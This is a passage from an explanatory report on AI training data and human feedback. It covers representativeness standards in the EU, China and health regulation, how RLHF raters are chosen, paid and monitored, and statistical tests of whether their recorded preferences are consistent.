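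A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025, along with others on training data and on annotation, including rules for annotators. The limits above come from the 2024 document, so anyone working under the national standard should take the figures from its text. GB/T standards are only recommended, but providers of many public services have to submit a security assessment to the authorities, which gives the recommendations considerable force. Providers can do the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it.

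The sampling rule is easy to apply and statistically reasonable for its purpose. If 4% of a corpus is unacceptable, a random sample of 4,000 will estimate that share with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, however large the corpus is. But the 4% limit still allows 40 million unacceptable documents in a corpus of a billion.

The result also depends on what counts as unacceptable. The annex to TC260-003 lists 31 risks, including discrimination, commercial offences, violations of people's rights and content that violates "core socialist values". Even if two examiners apply the list carefully and agree on a pass rate, the rate could be quite different under another country's law. Removing political views can raise a dataset's pass rate, but it also makes the dataset less representative of what people write and of public opinion.

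A small group also has little effect on an average over the whole corpus. Suppose all 2,000 conversations in C contained dangerous advice and all the others were fine. Since C makes up 1% of the collection, about 99% of a random sample would be acceptable, and the chatbot's data would normally pass both tests. The data would also pass if the developer had no conversations in C. TC260-003 did require several sources for each language and each type of data, which is a modest step towards diversity, but it set no minimum share for any group of people.

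The Chinese figures show that regulators can set a pass mark for data when they can define a fault in a single item, such as dangerous advice in a conversation. An examiner cannot judge from one conversation whether a collection is representative, because that depends on the collection as a whole.

### Recommendations for health data

Medicine has more specific advice on patient groups. In December 2024, STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 recommendations after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. Eighteen are about documenting health datasets and eleven are about using them.

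Under the recommendations, dataset makers should report which groups are in the data, how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, who is missing and why, and any known biases. People who use the data to build a system should identify the groups at risk in the system's particular setting and report how well it works for each. The recommendations connect the composition of the data with results for patients, which most general standards do not. They don't set a minimum number of patients or a maximum acceptable difference between groups.

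Medical device regulators have similar principles. In 2021 the American, Canadian and British regulators published ten principles of good machine learning practice. One is that data should represent the intended patients, with relevant characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity sufficiently represented in a sample of adequate size. An international forum of device regulators published its own version in January 2025. "Sufficiently" and "adequate" leave as much to judgment as Article 10 does, but a regulator's reviewers can question the manufacturer before a device reaches patients, at least where the device needs approval.

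In February 2026 ETUC reported a ballot on whether to start work on ISO/IEC TS 26312, a proposed specification for finding and treating bias when health organisations buy, introduce and monitor AI systems. Its proposed scope includes bias from unrepresentative data or labels, and applications that patients use themselves, so it could apply to the health chatbot if a hospital offered it.

For now, the assessor uses the STANDING Together recommendations as her list of questions because they most closely match the chatbot's purpose. She asks the developer to name the patients most at risk from a wrong answer and to report results for them in each language. She also follows EN 18286's approach and asks for a written limit on empty combinations, with reasons and the name of the person who approved it.

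| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | What it measures | Pass mark | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Law; duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 | No measure specified | "Sufficiently representative", without a number | Provider, notified bodies for many products, national authorities |
| prEN 18284 (datasets) | Draft | Representativeness, relevance, completeness, correctness | Not final | Provider or outside assessor, once in use |
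| prEN 18283 (bias) | Draft; English version dated November 2026 | Bias in data and models | Not final | Provider or outside assessor, once in use |
| EN 18286 (quality management) | Published; cited in October 2026 | Whether procedures exist and work | Provider sets limits for its own tests, in the 2025 draft | Provider and auditors |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Published; voluntary | Data quality, including representativeness (part 2) | Organisation sets its own objectives | Organisation or its auditors |
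| ETSI TR 104 180 | Published technical report | 18 metrics, including fairness and privacy | Warning signs for some results | Anyone with the data |
| AESIA's data guide | Published guidance | No measure of representativeness in the published summary | None for representativeness | Provider; the agency supervises |
| China's TC260-003 | Followed by GB/T 45654-2025 | Share of unlawful or harmful content | 96% acceptable in the manual sample, 98% in the automated one | Provider or a hired assessor, then the authorities |
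| STANDING Together | Published; voluntary | Groups in the data and results for each | None | Dataset makers, developers and reviewers |
| Device regulators' principles | Published guidance | No measure specified | "Adequate" sample size, without a number | Manufacturer and device regulators |

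## Choosing the people who give feedback and treating them fairly

The assessor has asked the health chatbot's developer for a datasheet on the preference data, to learn whose judgments shaped the chatbot and on what terms the developer obtained them. A developer can do well on one and badly on the other, for instance by recruiting a good cross-section of the country but underpaying the people recruited.

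### What a rater's judgment is for

The right choice of raters depends on what their judgments should contribute. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles.

- Extension: raters apply the developer's own views to more cases than the developer has time to judge.
- Evidence: raters tell the developer something it doesn't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is dangerous, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a phrase insulting.
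- Authority: raters decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, and the developer accepts their decision even when it disagrees.

A developer that wants to extend its own views can choose raters who agree with it and drop those who don't. It needs experts to establish facts, and it usually needs a sample of a community to learn that community's opinion. In Coyne's view, raters have the authority to decide a question only if they are a random or representative group, and removing dissenters from that group would undermine its authority.

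OpenAI's InstructGPT, for which about 40 contractors supplied the feedback, is an early example of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft minimum when selecting raters. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite earlier research reporting that half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi. Because the raters were selected for agreeing with the researchers, they probably conveyed little of what other people in the Philippines or Bangladesh think, despite the apparent geographic diversity. In 2022, Anthropic instead let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.

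Coyne warns that developers seem less responsible for any harm when they call their raters independent but keep control of the result. An assessor can test that claim of independence by asking who wrote the instructions, which raters the developer removed and how often it overruled the rest.

### Where feedback can come from

Contract workers suit extension because they are available in large numbers and a developer can train them to apply detailed guidelines. If the guidelines are vague, though, workers have to guess what the developer wants. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that a rater could take this as a request to follow company policy, public opinion or their own opinion.

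Experts can catch errors that other raters would miss. For *ProMedical* (2026), a project on medical chatbots, ten licensed physicians spent about half an hour on each pair of answers, and when two disagreed, a third, senior physician decided. Experts can also agree on more subjective qualities. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), two therapists made the same choice on 174 of 200 pairs of counselling replies. Still, a doctor who knows the right dose may not know which explanation a frightened parent will understand. Coyne notes that often only the people in a situation can foresee how something will harm them, which is a reason to include patients too.

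Ordinary users can judge the product in real use, but very few of them do, as the experiment with hearts on Meta's chatbot showed. Samples of the population can include people who have never used the product or have given up on it. Such samples are expensive to recruit, and most people in them can't tell whether medical advice is correct.

AI models are the cheapest source of feedback. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a model uses them to judge answers. Coyne reports that early studies found AI feedback about as good as human feedback, or better, on standard tests. Using AI feedback also spares people from reading disturbing outputs. But it still depends on human judgment, both in the principles and in the texts from which the model learned what words like "harmful" mean.

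*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) examined whose judgments AI models resemble when they label content for moderation. The researchers built a profile of each model's labels and compared it with individual people's labels. Profiles built from three datasets other than the one the people came from matched women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania most and men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa least. When the profile and the people came from the same dataset, the closest groups varied by model, so the pattern isn't a fixed property of AI judges. The results are still enough to reject the idea that an AI judge is neutral, so a developer who replaces raters with a model has to say whose views the model reproduces.

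### Wider samples: PRISM and Community Alignment

Concern about narrow feedback grew after *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) compared models' answers to US opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the researchers steered the models towards a particular group. The models reflected the views of people over 65 and widowed people especially poorly, and some of those trained on human feedback leaned left. Developers have since replaced these models. The mismatch can't be attributed to raters alone, because models also absorb opinions from their pre-training data.

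*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that links feedback to the people who gave it. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants discussed topics of their choice with 21 models and rated up to four competing answers at a time. They gave informed consent and earned £9 an hour.

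Model rankings depended on who was rating. One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. The team then simulated a developer who lets a small group choose one model for everyone. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the wider population liked less. In the American data, all-male groups made worse choices for the population than representative groups of the same size. All-white groups made slightly better choices on average, but worse ones for people who weren't white. An assessor who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white groups. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the answers on screen.

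PRISM's participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them used English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. Raters were told not to consider what the company might value, which is almost the reverse of InstructGPT's instructions. The dataset is of limited use for a health chatbot because the team excluded physical and mental health when generating the prepared prompts.

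### Whether different raters produce a different model

Differences in how groups rate answers matter only if they carry over into the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. They then trained separate copies of seven models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups.

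Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. These differences were small but consistent across the models. Technical choices mattered more, and keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 8.4 points more than training on the majority's rating did.

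An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring, and its judgments matched human experts' in 85% of cases. The scores therefore depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness, which may be closer to one group's view than another's. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model, but it can't show which group's model is better.

In some tasks, demographic groups hardly differ in their judgments. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, which of two actions was preferable in everyday situations. Raters from different groups chose the action that expressed a given trait about equally often. Two groups can have the same average and still disagree about particular situations, so this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. But it suggests that a developer should run a small trial before paying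 for a large, carefully balanced pool of raters.

### Why a balanced pool is not enough

Developers can use the word "balanced" very loosely. *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, describes its raters as "well-balanced and diverse". They were 56% women and came from varied occupations, but 89% were between 18 and 40. This pool could suit a fashion company, which is the case the description is meant for. It would be a poor choice for judging advice on medicines, which older people take most.

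Recruitment targets may not produce a representative sample. Zhang and colleagues gave their recruiting company targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education, but their sample in India was still 69% male. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The instructions and quality checks were in English, so everyone had to know some English, which made it harder to recruit people with less schooling. In India, 82% of the raters had completed at least a post-secondary education. After a second round of recruitment, the team selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people, but matched them only on age, gender and ethnicity. The team warns against treating the subset as fully representative.

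Group membership is also only a rough guide to opinion. In Ali's study, agreement about toxicity within each group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale similar to Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ten conservatives or ten women may therefore disagree widely among themselves, so choosing one to speak for the rest would be misleading. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that demographics don't predict who will judge consistently either.

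A more basic problem is that raters can choose only from the answers they see. A grieving person who wants an answer that draws on their faith can't express this if all four candidate answers are secular. Zhang's team surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the same five countries and compared their preferences with the usual answers of 21 models. People's values ranged widely from traditional to secular, and from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. The models' English answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive end and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

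The team tested the consequences by training a small Llama model to favour traditional values, with an AI judge choosing the preferred answer in each set. When the candidates were PRISM's original answers from 21 models, the trained model beat the untrained one in 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When one model wrote all the candidates together, with an instruction to represent diverse values, the trained model won 81% of comparisons. An assessor should therefore read a sample of the candidate answers, since even a representative group of people giving feedback can't make up for a narrow range of answers to choose from.

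### Pay and unpaid time

Pay for feedback varies greatly. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports research by Julián Posada of Yale University on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. The highest rate in the table below comes from *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which hired experts to judge answers for a test set.

| Raters | Pay per hour |
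|---|---|
| Experts for *Multimodal RewardBench* | $250 |
| Doctors in the United States, on Outlier | up to $180 |
| Community Alignment | $28 to $90, by country and education |
| Swahili speakers in Tanzania, on Outlier | up to $12.50 |
| PRISM | £9 |
| Physicians for *ProMedical* | about $8 |
| Tagalog speakers in the Philippines, on Outlier | up to $7.50 |

*ProMedical* describes its $4 per item as competitive, but at half an hour per item, a licensed physician earns $8 an hour. Scale AI says that Outlier's rates reflect skills, project details and location, and that people know the rate before they accept a task. Living costs explain part of the gap between countries, but the lower rates may still be too low to live on, so an assessor should compare each one with the local living wage, as guidelines from the non-profit Partnership on AI recommend.

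Hourly rates also leave out unpaid time. The Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025) reports that a lawsuit accuses Surge AI, which supplies raters to Meta and OpenAI, of not paying workers for training and of setting almost impossible time limits that reduced their pay. Surge AI did not respond to the newspaper. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over. China's TC260-003 addresses one of these problems by requiring providers to allow annotators enough time for each task. It also requires providers to train and test annotators.

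Several American lawsuits concern whether raters are independent contractors or employees, who have more legal protections. Scale AI and other defendants have agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses but deny breaking the law. By 17 November 2026, a judge had given the settlement preliminary but not final approval. A suit in Texas accuses Mercor, another supplier of expert raters, of setting contractors' pay, controlling their hours and watching their screens. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) reports a similar case involving thousands of students. These are allegations or settlements, not rulings that a company mistreated its raters.

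### Monitoring and consent

Developers have a legitimate reason to check who does the work. Posada interviewed a Venezuelan teacher whose 13-year-old son had found labelling work online and earned 18 cents in a few hours. But the checks can go much further than identity. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in four European countries. According to CNA's *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026), noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers monitor Outlier's workers and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. It also says that none of the four workers who asked for copies of their data received an answer.

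Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports that the company said it disclosed its practices and required consent, and that workers on certain projects choose to switch on a tool that records their screens. Whether this counts as free consent depends on what happens to those who decline. Outlier's terms, as Infobae quotes them, let the company close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason, so workers who decline have little protection against losing their accounts.

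Stored recordings can also leak. At least seven class actions alleged that a data breach at Mercor exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial data and screenshots, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims and says it complies with the law. A developer who needs only proof of age and qualifications can avoid much of this risk by collecting nothing else.

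### Disturbing material and the right to refuse

For a model to learn to avoid harmful outputs, someone has to look at them. In January 2025 contractors sued Scale AI, saying that their work had exposed them to "depraved images" and caused post-traumatic stress disorder. Two months later, a company spokesperson said that regulators and others misunderstood the company's work.

The longest legal fight is in Kenya and concerns content moderation, which differs from rating AI outputs but has similar risks. About 185 former Facebook moderators are suing Meta and its contractor Sama over pay, dismissals and damage to their mental health. Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it had no operations there and did not employ the moderators directly, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024.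 The case was still before the labour court in October 2026, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). Sama says it has provided living wages, medical cover and counselling.

Some of the moderators also formed the African Content Moderators Union, and Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports on Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for the people who train AI. These workers' jobs are insecure. News Ghana's *Meta Ends Sama Contract, Leaving Over 1,100 Kenyan Workers Jobless* reports that 1,108 people lost their jobs when Meta ended its data annotation contract with Sama in 2026. A developer that responds to criticism by dropping a contractor may therefore leave the workers worse off than if it had paid for better conditions.

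The right to refuse a task means little if people who use it lose their next one. A developer can describe the material before people accept the work, let them skip any item at full pay, and provide counselling that continues after the contract ends. Treating raters well may also improve the data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' state while they work could systematically distort their choices, and that the usual tests would miss this because they rely on the same raters. The size of the effect is unknown, but the case for treating raters decently doesn't depend on it.

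### Users who become raters

Participants in PRISM and in Ali's study knew that they were taking part in research on AI, but users of a chatbot may not realise that they are helping to train it. Lodoen and Orchard show a screen on which ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two answers, and write that they "presume" the choice will train a future reward model. An ordinary user can hardly have given informed consent by clicking when even two researchers who study the subject have to presume what the click is used for.

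Annotation can also affect other people's privacy. In February 2026 Swedish media reported on Kenyan annotators who labelled videos from Meta's camera glasses. According to PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya*, one annotator described a man who left his glasses on a bedside table before his wife came in and changed her clothes. Even if the man had agreed to share his recordings, his wife had not.

A thumbs-up on a health chatbot carries similar risks, because it is of little use for training without the conversation it rates. The developer should explain, next to the button, that the click and the conversation may be used to train later models and that people may read them. Users should be able to refuse without losing the service. The developer can delete a click on request and leave it out of future training, but can't easily remove its influence from a reward model already trained on it. The developer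 should tell users this before they click.

### A rater pool for the health chatbot

The datasheet for the preference data lists 60 contract workers, two of them nurses. All 60 read language A, eight also read B, and none reads C, so most of them compared machine translations of the conversations in B and C. They judged safety, clarity and tone in a single choice, following the developer's instructions. The developer is extending these workers' judgments to other people and can't present them as the opinion of the public.

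The assessor proposes a new pool and, as Coyne recommends, gives different raters different things to judge.

| Raters | Number | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, nurses and pharmacists | 8 per language | Whether the advice is correct and safe |
| Adults drawn at random from the population register | 200 per language | Whether the answer is clear and respectful |
| Carers and people with long-term illnesses | 30 per language | Whether someone could follow the advice at home |

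If the 600 adults matched the national proportions, only 30 would speak C, and a percentage based on their opinions could have a margin of error of 18 points. With 200 speakers, the margin is about 7 points. Everyone works in their own language on answers that differ in substance. The developer pays the same rate for the same work in A, B and C, including training time.

The pool leaves out adults who can't read and children, although many of the questions are about children. Random selection from a register misses people without a registered address, and people who are very ill will often decline. If C has several dialects, 200 speakers may include only a handful from the smallest. The 600 adults have no authority over the chatbot unless the developer agrees in advance to follow their judgments even when it would have decided differently.

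## Testing whether recorded preferences are real and reliable

Even a carefully chosen and fairly paid rater may record a choice without having a preference, because the task requires a choice even when both answers seem equally good or the subject is unfamiliar. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Bijean Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine raters' choices.

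RLHF relies on three assumptions: raters have preferences about the answers, the task captures those preferences, and combining many raters' choices recovers the true signal. Critics of majority voting mostly dispute the third assumption, but Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two, which must hold before the third matters. For example, a method that protects minority opinions will also protect random clicks if it can't distinguish between them. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they are concerned about judgments of harm, tone and values, where developers most want human guidance.

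### Four kinds of response

Survey researchers have studied this problem since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same questions at different times. On several political issues, many people answered almost at random when asked again months later. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers.

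Some people form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind, which psychologists call a constructed preference. Wording can then change their answers. For example, people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. Some also pick option A over B in a direct choice but give B the higher score when they rate each one separately.

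Ghafouri and colleagues add two more kinds of response: measurement artifacts and genuine preferences. The examples below are from PRISM, the dataset of feedback from 1,500 people. In each example, one person scored the same reply more than once.

| Response | What happens | Example from PRISM | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Remove it or give it less weight |
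| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a view, which may still be unsettled | A reply that agreed with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

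The team accepts that an unsteady preference can still be useful when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts for this reason has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn from that. The team objects to treating all variation this way, because some raters have no preference at all and others respond to the wording or position of the answers.

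### Repeating, rewording and reordering

To find non-attitudes, a developer can show raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. Repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each would add $250 to the $5,000 cost. Ghafouri and colleagues consider 15 to 20 repeated items enough to estimate one rater's consistency, which seems optimistic. If a rater gives the same answer on 16 of 20 items, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. That may be precise enough to spot somebody who clicks at random, but not to rank the other raters reliably.

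Rewording an item helps find constructed preferences. "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" should get similar scores from the same person. The new version must not change the substance, so "accurate and complete" can't replace "accurate".

Swapping the order of the two answers exposes careless raters. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer will be perfectly consistent on exact repeats, but will reverse every choice after the swap.

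None of these tests can detect that raters understand the question differently if each rater is consistent. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Analysts look for such differences by comparing people from different groups who otherwise rate alike and finding items that one group still scores differently. They can also ask raters what they thought the question meant. Even a consistent preference can be a poor guide for training, since a rater can consistently reward flattery.

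### Calculating agreement

Suppose one of the health chatbot's 60 contract workers judges 100 pairs of answers again after two weeks and makes the same choice 72 times. Someone who tossed a coin each time would repeat about 50 choices. An agreement coefficient takes account of this:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

= (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44

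As with Fleiss' kappa, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. With only 100 pairs, the 72% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the coefficient could be from about 0.26 to 0.62. The same formula works for two different raters who judge the same pairs.

Two workers with different habits could both score 0.44. One has firm preferences about 44 pairs and guesses on the other 56, repeating 28 of those guesses by luck. The other leans towards one answer in every pair and picks it 83% of the time. A developer should discard the first worker's guesses but could learn something from all of the second worker's choices. The coefficient is the same for both, so the assessor reads the 28 pairs on which the worker changed her answer. If most are exchanges of thanks, she was probably guessing on those.

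Expected agreement is higher than 50% when a worker favors the same side in both rounds. If the worker had clicked the left-hand answer 80% of the time in each round, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The coefficient would then be only 0.13, although she still repeated 72 choices.

### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they used a program to find pairs of similar prompts whose replies the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In the appendix, they checked a pool of 43,933 pairs and found that 55% were inconsistent.

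Both percentages are hard to interpret because PRISM participants often scored several different replies to one prompt. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the others, people may have given different scores because the replies differed.

The better evidence is a set of 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes included all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk, but the researchers considered the type of content when they classified each case, so their method partly produced this pattern. They selected only inconsistent cases, so the results don't show how common non-attitudes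 are in PRISM as a whole. The score for a greeting may also have depended on the other replies on screen.

For the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The team found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 comparisons by 100 annotators. In 240 of these (36%), the annotator's two ratings differed by at least 15 points. This figure overstates how inconsistent the annotators were, because four of the seven pairs differed in meaning. For instance, one prompt about cruelty to a cat was much more graphic than the other. In 106 comparisons, the annotator rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, which the team later classified as consistent.

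The three pairs with the same meaning are a fairer test. Their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%). The share was 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0. It was 5% for two harmless questions about bank executives. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and there were only seven pairs, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that wording sometimes changed a judgment completely.

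### What filtering changes and what it may remove

The team then examined how inconsistent annotators affect the overall result. It sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same size from all that person's ratings

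A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators, those with lower ratios, rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, not by the 13.2 points that the abstract presents as the effect of filtering.

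For each prompt, the team also repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether the majority considered it harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. According to the paper, removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix lists 17 reversals when only the more consistent half remained and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it doesn't give the total behind the percentage. Even so, a developer who collects five ratings per prompt should expect some safety labels to depend on which annotators are kept.

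This doesn't show that the filtered labels are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The ratio may also penalise careful judgment. Suppose a nurse rates a missed vitamin tablet as harmless and a missed insulin injection as dangerous, while a colleague rates both as dangerous. The nurse's ratings vary more within the theme of missed medicines, so the nurse could look less consistent. A filter based on this ratio might favour people who call everything in a sensitive theme harmful, which could explain part of the 13-point gap.

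Filtering can also remove people who are honestly undecided about a difficult question. The team acknowledges that strict thresholds may exclude valid judgments, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable opinion can look the same in the data. A developer can reduce these risks by removing unsuitable items, such as greetings, before removing people. Raters should also have an "unsure" button they can use without penalty.

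### When experts disagree

The tests so far mostly measure one person's consistency, but developers also need to know whether raters agree with each other. Experts sometimes agree more often. The two therapists mentioned earlier made the same choice on 174 of 200 pairs of counselling replies, which would give a coefficient of 0.74 if chance agreement were 50%.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, found much less agreement. Three psychiatrists scored 360 replies from four chatbots to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and self-harm. They used five-point scales for eight factors, including potential harm, empathy and whether the chatbot made its limits clear. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together, and they didn't know which chatbot had written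 each reply.

The main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.22 to 0.56. Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that also corrects for chance, ranged from −0.20 to 0.21, far below the usual minimum of 0.67.

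The psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes could be most dangerous. Their scores deviated from their average by about 0.60 points for replies that risked encouraging hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention disorders.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists to find out why. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another cared most about whether the reply would lead someone to seek help, and the third stressed the user's culture and circumstances. They differed most on whether the chatbot made its limits clear. The third psychiatrist gave high marks only when the chatbot explicitly stated that it was an AI and not a professional, and scored 332 of the 360 replies as 2 on this factor. The first was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't present its reply as therapy. Of the 170 replies that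 the first psychiatrist scored as 4, the third scored 163 as 2.

The team concludes that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies, which more training on the scales would not remove. The interviews support this, but the study can't rule out noise, because each psychiatrist scored each reply only once. Unclear instructions may also have contributed. If the psychiatrists had judged separately whether a reply contained an explicit disclaimer and whether it needed one, they would probably have agreed on the first question and disagreed only on the second.

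Scores can also show more disagreement than the pairwise choices used in RLHF. If one psychiatrist marks every reply a point lower than a colleague does, the intraclass correlation falls, but both may still prefer the same reply in every pair. Strictness doesn't explain all the disagreement here, though. The correlation between scores for empathy and for clear limits was 0.90 for one psychiatrist and 0.05 for another, so they seem to have had different ideas of what makes a good reply.

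### Whether strain changes raters' choices

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that raters' state could distort their choices. It predicts that raters under sustained strain would come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and delay practical advice. If many raters work under the same conditions, their choices could all shift in the same direction, and averaging would not cancel the shift.

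In the paper's example, raters make 20% of their choices under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the more comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall probability rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, say from 0.50 to 0.53. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this adds about 0.12 to the difference between the answers' scores. Reinforcement learning can then turn this small shift in raters' choices into a large effect on the chatbot, multiplying the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/β), or about 3.3 if β is 0.1.

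These figures are assumptions, and the paper has no data from raters to support them. Its evidence on strain comes mainly from content moderation. It also describes a planned pilot study that would test whether researchers can reliably measure the comforting style in three versions of an open model. Even a successful pilot wouldn't show that strained raters caused the style. To show that, researchers would need developers' records of what raters had read and how their choices changed, or a controlled experiment.

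A developer could start by showing workers the same pairs at the beginning and end of a shift. Suppose one answer in each of the contract worker's 100 pairs was more comforting than the other, and she changed her choice in 28 pairs, 20 times towards the more comforting answer. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. That would justify a closer look at her working conditions, though she might have learned something about the task.

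### Noise, unclear instructions or a real difference

Low agreement between raters can have several causes, and each calls for a different response. Collecting more ratings helps average out noise, but it can't fix a confusing question. If the raters really want different things, averaging may produce a score that none of them would defend. An assessor can distinguish these causes by combining the tests.

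| Cause | The same rater judges the pair again | The developer clarifies the question | Raters explain their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Often makes a different choice | Disagreement remains | They give no clear reason |
| Unclear instructions | Usually makes the same choice | Disagreement shrinks | They describe different tasks |
| Real difference | Usually makes the same choice | Disagreement remains | They describe the same task but have different priorities |

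Mixtures are common, and a constructed preference can look like noise. Long discussions can also create false agreement because raters may conform to the group, as Jafari and colleagues warn. After a developer changes the instructions, raters should therefore judge the pairs again, each working alone.

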